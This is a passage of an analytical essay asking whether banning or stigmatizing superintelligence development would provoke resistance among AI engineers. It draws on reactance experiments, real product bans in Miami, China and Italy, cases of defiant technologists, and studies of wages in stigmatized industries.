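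Bushman and Stack's third experiment tested whether violence warnings attract viewers through reactance or simply by telling people who enjoy violence which films contain it. They compared warnings with labels that only informed. An information label might say that a film contained some violence, while a warning would add that viewer discretion was advised. Students were more interested in films with the warning, although both labels told them about the violence, which supports reactance over the simpler explanation.

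However, the result depends heavily on the materials. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) lists nine earlier experiments on ratings and warnings for films, music, television and games. Five found a forbidden-fruit effect, two found it only for boys or only for one rating system, and two didn't find it. In many of them, participants had little to go on except a short description and a conspicuous warning. Bushman and Stack printed theirs in capitals between asterisks. In another experiment, students saw a list of nine album titles and learned that one was the only album that Britain had declared legally obscene, which probably made them curious. The only earlier experiment with realistic materials was one of the two that didn't find the forbidden-fruit effect. It used real album covers with ordinary "explicit lyrics" stickers, and the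 stickers made the albums less attractive.

Gosselt and colleagues then ran their own, more realistic test. They showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the full covers of real but unfamiliar DVDs or games. Some covers carried the usual small symbols for age limits, violence, sex and bad language. The age symbols had no effect. On a ten-point scale, pupils gave an average of 6.01 to products they were too young for, 6.02 to those they were old enough for, and 6.00 to those without an age symbol. Content warnings had no significant effect on the teenagers and slightly put off the younger children. Even the 270 pupils who scored relatively high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking didn't prefer the forbidden products.

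The pupils may have had so much other information that a small symbol hardly mattered. They may also have overlooked the symbols, though the younger children's lower ratings suggest that at least some pupils noticed them. If richer information weakens the effect, AI engineers should be less affected than the public, because they know in detail what the work involves and what it pays. A teenager who has heard only that superintelligence is illegal and could destroy the world is more like a student reading about the obscene album.

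Age and sex could matter too. An earlier review, which Gosselt and colleagues summarize, found that warnings made media less attractive to children under about eight. The warnings' appeal then rose with age until about 22, when many people choose their first job, and declined afterward. The same review found an average effect of 0.25 for males and almost none for females, and AI engineers are mostly men. But the review covered the kind of experiments that Gosselt and colleagues criticize for using artificial materials, so these differences may not apply to how people choose jobs.

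### Wanting the cheese and eating it

An experiment with cream cheese shows why it matters whether researchers measure desires or choices. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) offered 360 psychology students full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free cream cheese. A third of the students saw labels giving each cheese's fat content, a third saw the same information plus a warning from the Surgeon General that fatty food increases the risk of heart disease, and a third saw no labels. The students rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese and then chose one to eat.

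The students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese somewhat more than those who saw only the fat content, though the difference wasn't quite significant. They didn't want it more than the students who saw no label at all, so Bushman's conclusion that the warning "only made them want to eat the fatty product more" is misleading. He found that plain information reduced the desire for fatty cheese while a warning didn't.

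But when choosing what to eat, the students who had seen the warning picked lower-fat cheeses than those who had seen no label. The warning worked about as well as the plain information. It would have seemed useless if the researchers had asked only the first question.

Bushman suggested that people dismiss the dangers of television more easily than those of fat. Nearly everyone thinks that violent television harms other people but not themselves, while few think that fat won't harm their own arteries. He also thought that warnings influence behaviour more when a reasonably satisfactory alternative is readily available, such as the reduced-fat cheese on the same table.

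By this reasoning, an AI engineer could respond either way. He has alternatives, since other software companies would pay him well, though perhaps less. But he can easily blame the danger on someone else. For a safety researcher like Barak, a warning about the risk may even be a reason to stay.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

People often accept a restriction instead of resisting it, deciding that what it forbids was never worth much or that the rule is sensible. Researchers call this rationalization. It is roughly the opposite of reactance, and there is plenty of evidence for it too. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons thought that which response people had depended on whether the restriction was "absolute", meaning complete, certain and permanent. A restriction isn't absolute if it has exemptions, needs further approval, is hard to enforce, or might be repealed.

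Laurin reasoned in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With* that people who can do nothing about a restriction are better off if they "just give up". If they might still defeat it, wanting the restricted thing more motivates them to fight.

In the first of their two experiments, Laurin and colleagues told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The last group read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

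Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than students who had read about no law, while those who thought it only probable viewed them less favourably. Both effects came from students who drove often, and were about equally large among them (standardized coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40). Students who seldom drove showed neither effect. This fits Brehm's theory, since a person who never drives loses nothing when the limit falls.

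The students might instead have inferred that a law that was certain to take effect must be a good one, because nobody seemed to oppose it, and that a law still awaiting a vote was more dubious. To test this, Laurin and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 258 American adults read about the dangers of using a mobile phone while driving. Some also read about a ban that was certain, very likely or somewhat likely. Half of the participants read only about the United States, and the other half only about India. If people were simply judging the ban by how likely it was, it should hardly have mattered which country was imposing it.

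Americans who read that an American ban on phone use while driving was certain said that such use was less important to them than did those who read about no ban. Those who read that the ban was only likely said it was more important to them than the no-ban group did. Reading about an Indian ban had no clear effect. People responded to a ban with a small chance of failing much as they did to one with a reasonable chance of failing.

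The Indian condition also bears on the worry that banning something makes it look more valuable. The participants evidently didn't infer from India's ban that phoning while driving was desirable. But Americans already knew what it was like to use a phone in a car. A foreign defence ministry knows much less about superintelligence, so it could learn more from another country's ban.

These experiments are ingenious but small. The first had 76 students in three groups of about 25. Across all the students, including those who rarely drove, chance alone would produce a difference in resistance this large about 6% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The second experiment had about 32 people in each of eight groups. Its results are clearer, but one of the main comparisons, between a very likely ban and no ban, only just met that standard. The pattern is plausible and appeared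 twice, but a much larger experiment could easily show a weaker effect.

Certainty probably isn't the only condition, either. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people viewed a restrictive policy favourably if nobody had drawn their attention to how restrictive it was, or if their minds were too occupied to dwell on it. People resisted when they noticed the restriction and could think about it. AI engineers would have plenty of time to think about a law that could end their careers, and its sponsors' talk of a "corporate death penalty" makes the restriction hard to overlook.

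### A proposed ban and an enacted one

If these findings apply to AI, a ban should provoke the most resistance before it becomes law. The Sanders-Casar bill is an uncertain restriction because its passage is doubtful. An engineer at a frontier developer who takes the bill seriously should therefore value his freedom to build superintelligence more than he did before Sanders announced it. If a version passed and he believed it would last, he should start to think superintelligence was a worse idea than he had believed.

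The finding that likelihood made little difference is a problem for campaigners. Each gain in Congress should deter investors a little more, but if reactance works as it did in the experiment, the engineer's resistance would stay about the same until the ban was nearly certain and then turn into acceptance. A campaign that stalled, with a bill that always seemed about to pass, would meet the full resistance and get only part of the deterrence. However, neither experiment tested a restriction that was very unlikely to take effect. People who think a ban has no chance probably don't feel much threatened by it, so resistance should be weak at first.

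Even an enacted ban might not seem absolute to the people it restricts. The Statement on Superintelligence sets sensible conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition, but a prohibition that can end gives developers something to fight for. A ban in one country leaves engineers free to move to another, and the next Congress could repeal it. Laurin and colleagues suggest that how people perceive a restriction may matter much more than its legal form, and that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to accept even when they are certain. An engineer whose employer the government had just dissolved might see a ban that way.

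Stigma without a law is less certain still. Nobody votes on it, and an engineer who dislikes his neighbours' disapproval can hope they will change their minds. Miller wants stigma to come first so that a ban becomes possible, but this evidence suggests that his campaign would face the greatest resistance for most of its duration. But if the taboo became so complete that no respectable person could even propose building superintelligence, most people would probably treat the prohibition as a fact of life.

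Resistance to an uncertain ban needn't lead to more development, though. According to Laurin, people want a restricted thing more because wanting it motivates them to fight the restriction. An AI engineer could do that by signing a petition or donating to a senator's opponent, without building a larger model. This resistance would mainly increase the political backlash, and it would presumably weaken once the law was secure.

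### From a laboratory to a career

None of these experiments tested AI researchers or forbade AI, and none of the restrictions threatened much that participants cared about deeply. A student who resented a warning about cheese could also say so without risking his income or friends.

Higher stakes could change the result in either direction. An engineer's career matters far more to him than a record, so by Brehm's theory he should feel more reactance when someone threatens it. But defiance would also be riskier for him, especially if it could lead to prison or a ban from the industry. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger. The cream cheese results at least suggest that people can resent a warning and still follow it.

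The experiments were also short. Gosselt and colleagues' sessions lasted about ten minutes, and each pupil rated the covers alone. Anger over a message may fade by the evening, or it may grow if a person hears the same accusation every week and discusses it with equally angry colleagues. Experiments on isolated individuals can't detect a counter-identity, because participants have no group to impress.

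Psychotherapy studies provide some evidence from longer periods and from people with more at stake. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, found that highly reactant patients did better when their therapists were less directive. The effect was large, at 0.79 standard deviations, which means that a patient whose therapist made this adjustment would do better than one whose therapist didn't about 71% of the time. Patients have usually asked for help, unlike engineers denounced by strangers online, so the comparison is loose. But the finding suggests that people differ a lot in how they respond to orders, and that average effects can hide a group for whom pressure works badly. If Miller is right that decades of hostility select for ornery researchers, this group would make up a growing share of a stigmatized field.

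## What followed real bans on products, information and technologies

Governments sometimes ban things people use every day, which a laboratory experiment can't do. Researchers can then compare people under the ban with similar people elsewhere, and they have measured the response to bans on a detergent, a social network and a chatbot. Individual technologists have also defied prohibitions on encryption, on cloned and gene-edited babies, and on printable guns. Those cases provide less precise evidence, but they involve people who had a lot to lose.

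### Miami's detergent ban

On January 1, 1972, the Florida county that includes Miami banned the sale, possession and use of detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) used the ban to test Brehm's theory of reactance. About two months after the ban began, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal, to rate the phosphate detergent they had used most in the previous six months. The women rated seven qualities, such as whiteness and stain removal, on an 11-point scale, and the average was about 8.6 in Miami and 8.0 in Tampa.

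Miami women, who lived under the ban, were also less enthusiastic about the law than Tampa women, though they still leaned slightly in favour of it. They averaged 2.76, against 2.20 in Tampa, on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement that the law should restrict phosphate detergents and 5 meant strong disagreement.

Something other than reactance could explain the higher ratings in Miami. Women there had just spent weeks using phosphate-free detergent, and if it cleaned less well, their old brand would have looked better. Mazis therefore made a second comparison, within Miami. One big manufacturer had quickly released phosphate-free versions of all its brands, so 23 of the women could keep buying a familiar name. Another 44 had to switch brands because their manufacturers were slower. Both groups were using a new product, but the switchers had lost more of their choice.

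The switchers rated phosphate-free detergent about a point lower than the other women did (roughly 6.9 against 7.9). About 71% of them thought it cost more to use, compared with 30% of the women who had kept their brand. But the two groups rated the forbidden detergent almost identically. The switchers' extra resentment seems to have lowered their opinion of the substitute instead. Mazis noted that the women already liked their old detergents, which left little room for the ratings to rise. The switchers, who had been customers of the slower companies, may also have differed from the other women in other ways, since nobody assigned them to a brand at random.

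Some households smuggled phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties or stocked up before the ban. This is the most striking defiance in the study, but Mazis didn't report how many households did it. He also declined to attribute it to reactance, because the smugglers and hoarders might have been the people who already liked phosphates most.

If AI engineers behaved like the switchers, a ban might make them complain about their new jobs in medical software without making superintelligence more glamorous. Judging by the women who kept their brand, people at a company that could keep selling AI under its own name, and had to give up only the most dangerous work, would probably resent a ban less than people at a company that the government dissolved.

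### Instagram and the students in Beijing

China suddenly blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Users on the mainland could then reach it only with a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts collected about 419,000 Instagram posts from the weeks before and after the block, all tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376.

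The censors succeeded in cutting use of the site by nearly half, but a remarkable 53% of users kept using it, given that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for tools to get around censorship. Many who stayed evidently got a VPN to reach the site. One VPN app went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in a single day.

The VPNs also gave users access to everything else China had blocked. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose more than sixfold on the day of the block, and views of banned Chinese-language Wikipedia pages jumped. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. The newcomers mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but within about a day they were mentioning Hong Kong's politics roughly as often as established users did. The protests don't seem to explain the rush to Twitter, because it began with the block, three days after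 the protests started, and Hong Kong had no similar jump.

The block therefore backfired in one respect, by giving many apolitical people access to forbidden political material. But it drove away more Instagram users than it attracted, so *b* was smaller than *d*, in the terms used earlier.

An experiment in Beijing at first seems to contradict this. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities, excluded those who already had a tool for bypassing censorship, and offered one free for 18 months to a random two-thirds of the rest. According to their 2018 draft, only 55% activated it, compared with 86% of students offered a free video-streaming account. Fewer than 5% of the tool's active users regularly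 read foreign news.

Some students were also encouraged for four months to read foreign news. Newsletters about foreign news sites had little effect on their reading, but small payments for visiting the Chinese edition of the New York Times increased it. These students kept reading more foreign news after the payments stopped, and by the end about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. They had evidently underestimated how much they would value it. Fear of the government doesn't seem to explain their earlier indifference, since a little money was enough to overcome it.

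The two results are compatible because the Instagram users lost something they were used to, while the students were offered something they had never had. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship, points out that the Instagram users could have got a VPN earlier but didn't until the block. The students' behaviour also fits this explanation. Those who actively used the free tool but weren't encouraged to read the news spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, so they too would take some trouble to reach entertainment and useful services.

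Demand can also change without any new prohibition. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2020) found that more people evaded the censors when the pandemic made them want news.

The Beijing experiment is evidence against the idea that forbidden things are attractive simply because they are forbidden. China had blocked these newspapers for years, and the students were young, clever and had been given a way around the block, but most still didn't look at them. This is roughly consistent with Laurin's experiments, since people have had time to accept a long-standing restriction.

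An engineer who already trains frontier models resembles an Instagram user, because a ban would interrupt his work and give him a reason to evade it. A teenager who has never trained a model is more like the Beijing students. A prohibition should therefore provoke less evasion if it comes before many people have built careers on the forbidden work, but it is already rather late for that. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects when a ban is sudden, the banned thing has no good substitute, and evasion is unlikely to be punished. A ban on superintelligence with 20-year prison terms would at least not meet the last condition.

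### Italy's month without ChatGPT

*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024) describes how ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy from March 31 to April 28, 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data. The ban restricted the use of an AI product on privacy grounds. It didn't stop anyone from building AI or suggest that the work was shameful.

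People often cite Italy's ChatGPT ban as proof that such restrictions are harmful and futile, partly because of an early paper. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023) compared 1,786 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. It reported that the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers had been busy looking for a way around the block.

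The 50% figure covers only the chance that a programmer published a release (a finished version of a program for others to download), and only among programmers who listed an employer or other organization on their profiles. Their total activity on GitHub didn't change significantly, and programmers who listed no organization showed no significant effect on any measure.

The same economists have since replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and found no significant change in output overall. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.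 ChatGPT may have held beginners back because its code was often wrong in 2023 and they were worse at spotting the mistakes, or because it distracted them. The data can't show which explanation is right, but they no longer support the claim that Italian programming collapsed and then recovered.

The evidence of evasion has held up better. On the first working day of the ban, Google search interest in VPNs in Italy rose 52 percentage points more than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from trends in other European countries. The increase faded over the next three days, as it would if people had found a VPN and stopped searching. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week. But the economists had no data on VPN use, and ordinary use of Tor hardly changed. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant,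 remained available, so many programmers had no need to evade the ban.

### Wanting the tool or wanting what is forbidden

An Italian who searched for a VPN on April 3 may have wanted ChatGPT for the same reason as in March. To show that the ban itself aroused desire, researchers would need to find new users who had ignored ChatGPT while it was legal, or total use that rose above its earlier level. Nobody has shown either in Italy. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in firms with less. Investors probably marked these firms down because the ban took away a useful tool, which suggests that many people wanted ChatGPT for practical reasons.

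Instagram passes neither test because its Chinese audience shrank. In Miami, women under the ban rated phosphates more highly than women in Tampa did, but their disappointment with the substitute could explain much of the difference. People evaded all three bans, and in each case most or all of the evasion came from those who already liked the product.

This matters for a taboo on superintelligence because the two kinds of demand respond to different policies. If researchers want to build it for the money, the medical benefits or the intellectual challenge, they will try to get round a ban however politely its supporters speak. If the condemnation itself attracts them, softer language might help a lot. The bans in Miami, China and Italy suggest that the first kind of demand is much bigger. But none of those bans made customers feel ashamed, so they are weak evidence of how people react to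 being called wicked.

### Phil Zimmermann and the encryption rules

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. The program let anyone with a home computer encrypt email so strongly that, as far as anyone knew, even intelligence agencies couldn't read it. American law allowed people to use such software within the country but classed it as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Zimmermann gave PGP away, an acquaintance put it on computer networks, and it soon spread abroad.

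The threat of a prohibition affected Zimmermann's timing. In 1991 the Senate was considering a bill which said that communications companies should make sure the government could read people's messages, and he hurried to release PGP before it could pass, much like the Miami households that stocked up in December. But he had been working on the program for years. Although he wrote defiantly in his essay *Why I Wrote PGP* that "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy," the reason he gave for writing the program was that people needed privacy.

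Some of his admirers enjoyed the prohibition more openly. In the mid-1990s, programmers wore T-shirts printed with a few lines of encryption code and a notice that the shirt was a munition and supposedly couldn't be shown to foreigners. This is a very clear example of a counter-identity, because the joke depended on the rule. But the wearers already cared about encryption, and wearing the shirt as a hobby didn't take much courage.

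Zimmermann suffered more for his defiance. He missed five mortgage payments while finishing the program, and from 1993 to 1996 he was under federal criminal investigation and could have gone to prison. Prosecutors closed the case without charging him. He then founded a company to sell PGP, and another firm bought it in 1997. He said PGP had become the world's most widely used email encryption software "despite government persecution", though the investigation surely also publicized it to some extent.

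PGP spread because it was free to copy. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, since the export rules didn't cover printed matter, and people abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government largely dropped the rules in 2000. Zimmermann had helped make them look absurd, but software companies that were losing foreign customers had probably done more to persuade it.

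Having a copy of PGP didn't mean a person could use it. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with it, and most of them failed. Encryption reached ordinary people mainly through browsers and messaging apps that turned it on for them, after it had become legal and respectable.

### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many governments quickly banned the cloning of people. Several people then announced plans to do it. Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, said he would open a human cloning clinic. The fertility specialists Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos announced a joint project in 2001. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called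 Eve. It never let independent scientists test her DNA, and nobody has proved that Clonaid or any of the others cloned a baby.

Seed and Clonaid would have attracted little attention by announcing a new infertility treatment, but their announcements about human cloning made front pages around the world because the idea shocked people. The outrage brought them notoriety, and perhaps glamour, but no known clones resulted. Cloning a person would have required a large supply of human eggs, skilled embryologists and many women willing to risk failed pregnancies. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

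Miller credits moral disgust with stopping human cloning, and he may be right. But cloning was also dangerous and unreliable, and hardly anyone needed it because ordinary fertility treatment already helped most couples who wanted a child. It might have made little progress even if nobody had objected.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, got much further. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and a Chinese court later found that he and his colleagues had forged an ethical approval. A third edited child was born in 2019.

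He doesn't seem to have wanted to be an outlaw. He had drafted ethical principles for embryo editing, prepared friendly videos in English, and arranged to speak at an international summit. In one video he said, "families need this technology and I'm willing to take the criticism for them." He apparently expected to follow the pioneers of in vitro fertilization, whom many had condemned before they became heroes. Expecting opinion to change may be a more dangerous motive than reactance, because it lets a researcher discount any amount of present disapproval. Someone building superintelligence could easily reason the same way.

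Condemnation was nearly unanimous. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues also received sentences, one of them suspended. After his release in 2022 he returned to research and began to play up his notoriety on social media, so his punishment may have partly caused his taste for defiance.

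Others didn't rush to copy He Jiankui. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos, but the health ministry called it premature, and he has announced no births. In 2025, however, an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its founders presented themselves as the responsible alternative to He. If the taboo on editing babies eventually gives way, cautious people with investors will probably have done more to weaken it than He Jiankui, who went to prison.

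### Printable guns

Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, is the clearest example of someone attracted by a prohibition. He described himself as an anarchist, and in 2012 he founded Defense Distributed to design guns that people could make with a 3D printer. His first pistol, the Liberator, was a crude plastic device that fired one shot. An American who merely wanted a gun could buy a far better one in a shop, but Wilson wanted to show that gun control was impossible because the state couldn't stop people from printing their own.

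Stigma did affect Wilson's suppliers. The crowdfunding site Indiegogo shut down his appeal for money, and the manufacturer Stratasys took back the printer he had leased. Miller hopes AI companies would lose suppliers in the same way, but these losses barely slowed Wilson down, because he could raise small sums elsewhere and use another printer.

In May 2013 Defense Distributed posted the Liberator's files online. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, according to Forbes. The State Department then ordered Wilson to take them down, citing the export rules it had once applied to encryption. He complied, but by then the files were also on sites he didn't control. The order probably increased interest in the files, though most of the 100,000 downloads came before it.

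Wilson spent years in court with the government, which settled with him in 2018, but a group of states then persuaded a judge to block the files again. He also became famous, and official disapproval helped his business because he was selling defiance. Wired had put him on a list of the world's most dangerous people before he had printed a working pistol, and he published a memoir titled *Come and Take It*.

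Other designers soon improved on the Liberator. In 2020 a German using the name JStark released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people could make without parts controlled by European law. The initials stand for an obscenity followed by "gun control". After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, rebels there made and used it because they badly needed weapons and couldn't easily buy them. In the United States, where guns are easy to get, most people who downloaded the Liberator probably never printed it.

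### Does defiance spread when copying is cheap?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that defiance spreads when the forbidden thing is easy to copy, and stalls when it needs rare equipment, a lot of money or institutional support. People could copy PGP and the gun files for free, and both spread, whereas human cloning could not be reproduced by sharing a file. The bans on Instagram and ChatGPT also fit, because people could evade them with a cheap VPN and didn't have to build a social network or a chatbot themselves.

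Easy copying isn't enough, however. People also have to want the forbidden thing, and it helps if they can't easily get a legal version. Nearly half of the Beijing students didn't activate a free tool, and few Americans needed a plastic pistol.

He's case suggests that the need for other people's cooperation matters more than the price of the equipment. CRISPR is fairly cheap, and thousands of fertility clinics have the skills to handle embryos. But He also needed willing couples, colleagues and apparent ethical approval, and he lost access to them once the world knew what he was doing. A hospital was harder for him to replace than a printer was for Wilson.

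The comparison has a serious weakness, because the things that were easy to copy also had weaker taboos. Encryption and guns had millions of respectable defenders, while cloned babies had almost none. Four or five cases can't show which difference mattered more. A better test would be something easy to copy that nearly everyone abhors, or something hard to copy that many people admire.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, a taboo on training superintelligence has a better chance of working, because frontier training costs billions and depends on chip makers, power companies and large teams. A lone programmer inspired by Zimmermann couldn't do it at home. A willing government still could, however, and cheaper computing would gradually make cooperation less necessary. A trained model is also much easier to copy than to create. If someone published the weights, the numbers that store what a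 model has learned, a taboo could do about as little to stop their spread as the State Department could with the Liberator files. The taboo would therefore have to work mainly before anyone finished the training.

Zimmermann, He and Wilson are also a misleading sample, because defiance made them famous. While Zimmermann was under investigation, Netscape obeyed the same export rules by giving foreign customers a browser with deliberately weak encryption. Lotus gave the US government part of each key in the international edition of its Notes software. These products had many more users than PGP, but people don't celebrate them for complying. Miami's detergent makers also complied, by changing their recipes, and no one has counted the fertility doctors who could have edited an embryo and decided against it.

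A fair estimate of defiance has to include everyone who could have defied the ban. Hobbs and Roberts came close to doing this for Instagram, so their study shows the 47% of users who disappeared as well as the 53% who stayed. The available histories of encryption, cloning and guns describe the people who broke the rules and leave out most of those who followed them.

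## Workers and investors in stigmatized industries

Tobacco, gambling and weapons companies are legal in most countries, but many people despise them. They still have to hire staff and raise money, so their wages and share prices should show roughly how much this stigma costs them. Wages and share prices also reflect the decisions of people who refused to work for or invest in these companies, and histories of famous rule-breakers leave such people out.

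### The wage for immoral work

Adam Smith thought in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" partly because the public looked down on them. He expected that if the prejudice faded, more people would seek the work and pay would fall. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tested this idea with Swiss wage data and two laboratory experiments.

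In their model, a worker accepts a job if *w* − *c* − *θI* ≥ *u*, where *w* is the wage, *c* the cost of effort, *I* how immoral people generally think the job is, *θ* how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and *u* the value of her best alternative. Suppose two engineers would each write ordinary software for $200,000, but the first wants an extra $10,000 to work on superintelligence and the second an extra $100,000. A company that needs both, and pays them equally, has to pay each $300,000, which is $90,000 more than the first would have accepted. If it needs only one, it will hire the first for $210,000. Stigma therefore raises pay and selects workers who mind immoral work less.

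Schneider and colleagues asked 177 students to rate how immoral various Swiss industries were, then compared the ratings with the wages of about 32,600 workers. After adjusting for age, experience, managerial duties and several other factors, they found that industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 15% more per hour. To avoid choosing industries that suited their theory, they also had research assistants who didn't know the theory draw up a new list. With that list, the premium was 7% using students' ratings and 9% using ratings from a broader sample of the Swiss public.

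These figures can't show that immorality caused the higher pay, because the industries with bad ratings included moneylending, and finance pays well for many other reasons. The experiments avoid this problem by changing only the morality of the job.

In the first experiment, 240 students in Zurich first played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at the expense of another person and a malaria charity. About a quarter lied for gain. The students then competed for jobs in groups of six over 15 rounds, and everyone in a group saw photographs of those who took the jobs. In some groups the job was to give a client harmless advice. In others it was to recommend the one option that would cost both the client and the charity money, while claiming in writing that it would save the most children.

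The dishonest job paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round on average than the harmless job, which paid around three francs. The pay gap grew over time, although students who refused the dishonest job could see others earning well from it. Students who had lied in the die game offered to do the dishonest job in 91% of rounds, compared with 62% for the other students. Over a fifth of those other students never offered, even though they could have asked for 50 francs. Groups with the dishonest job also filled about a quarter fewer jobs than groups with the harmless one.

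The less scrupulous students wanted more pay for the dishonest job than for the harmless one (an average of 3.56 francs, against 2.89). If condemnation had attracted them, they should have accepted less. The model doesn't allow for attraction, because it assumes that *θ* is never below zero. A person who enjoyed outraging others would have a negative *θ* and would take a pay cut to do it. There may have been a few such students, but not enough to show in the average.

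### Scruples that don't reduce the harm

A student might have refused the dishonest job because refusing protected the charity, or because she didn't want to do it herself. Schneider and colleagues separated these motives in a second experiment, with 354 students. The immoral job was now to give Americans a false statement that played down gun deaths among children, and to move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Computer players filled any vacancy, so refusing didn't reduce the number of jobs done. But a student who took the job could pay 0.20 francs to make the transfer smaller, which the computer players never did.

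Someone who cared only about results should therefore have wanted the job. But students who had behaved honestly in the earlier game held it about 21 percentage points less often than the others. In the last five rounds, the job paid 0.95 francs on average, compared with about 0.60 for an equivalent job that moved money towards gun safety. One participant walked out and gave up the earnings, knowing this wouldn't change the donations.

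This is a problem for anyone who wants a stigma to make AI development safer as well as smaller. The experiment suggests that a strong stigma would deter many safety researchers like Barak, including some who could do good in AI development. Among the students who took the jobs, the honest ones paid for the better outcome in 40% of cases, compared with 16% for the others.

Surprisingly, students in the immoral job paid for the better outcome 17 percentage points more often than students in the gun-safety job. Schneider and colleagues suggest that higher wages made generosity easier, or that people wanted to make up for doing something bad. So Zoltu was probably right to worry about who remains in a stigmatized field, but those who remain won't necessarily all behave worse.

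The students were choosing between a few francs and mild embarrassment in front of strangers, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to careers. There is some similar evidence from real companies. Recruiters told CNBC in 2019 that Facebook had struggled to hire talented people after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its users' data. Tobacco companies have warned shareholders about the same difficulty. But Facebook's workforce grew by about a quarter in 2019.

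### How condemned workers keep their self-respect

People who do "dirty work", the sociologists' term for jobs that outsiders find disgusting, degrading or immoral, often think well of themselves. To explain this, Ashforth and Kreiner argue in *How can you do it?* (1999) that outsiders' contempt helps these workers form a strong group culture, which then protects them from that contempt.

The culture gives members ways to think about the work. They can reframe it, as when an undertaker says he comforts the bereaved or a defence lawyer says even guilty people deserve a fair trial. They can recalibrate, changing the standard so that a small but admirable part of the job counts for more. Or they can refocus on something that carries no stigma, such as the pay or the skill involved. They also give less weight to critics, whom they may consider ignorant or hypocritical, and more to colleagues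 and customers.

All of these defences are easy to imagine at a frontier developer. An engineer could say that AI will cure diseases, or that a more reckless company would build superintelligence if hers didn't. She could judge herself by the few weeks she spent on safety tests, or simply enjoy the mathematics. If her friends outside the company disapproved, she could spend more time with her colleagues.

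These defences mostly reduce *d*, the effort the stigma deters, because they keep people who might otherwise have left. They don't necessarily increase *b*, since an undertaker can be proud of his work without persuading anyone else to take it up. A close-knit culture could attract recruits, but the theory mainly explains how workers cope with a stigma, not why anyone would seek it out.

It is also hard to tell how much of the culture comes from stigma. Miners, police officers and slaughterhouse workers share danger or unpleasant conditions, and many work odd hours, which would bring them together even if everybody admired them. A 2006 follow-up, *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work*, extended the theory to milder cases and added system justification, the tendency of people to accept a social order that ranks them low. Some workers may therefore partly agree with their critics. AI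 engineers differ from most of these groups because they already have money and prestige, which probably makes contempt easier to bear and gives them less need to unite against it.

### From "human cockfighting" to prime time

Mixed martial arts, which combines boxing, wrestling and other fighting styles, gained more from its bad reputation. Its main promoter, the Ultimate Fighting Championship, held its first event in 1993 and advertised fights with almost no rules. Senator John McCain called the sport "human cockfighting", and 36 states banned it. Within about two decades, it was legal in all but two states, according to the Illinois News Bureau's *Scholars document media's role in evolution of 'ultimate fighting'*.

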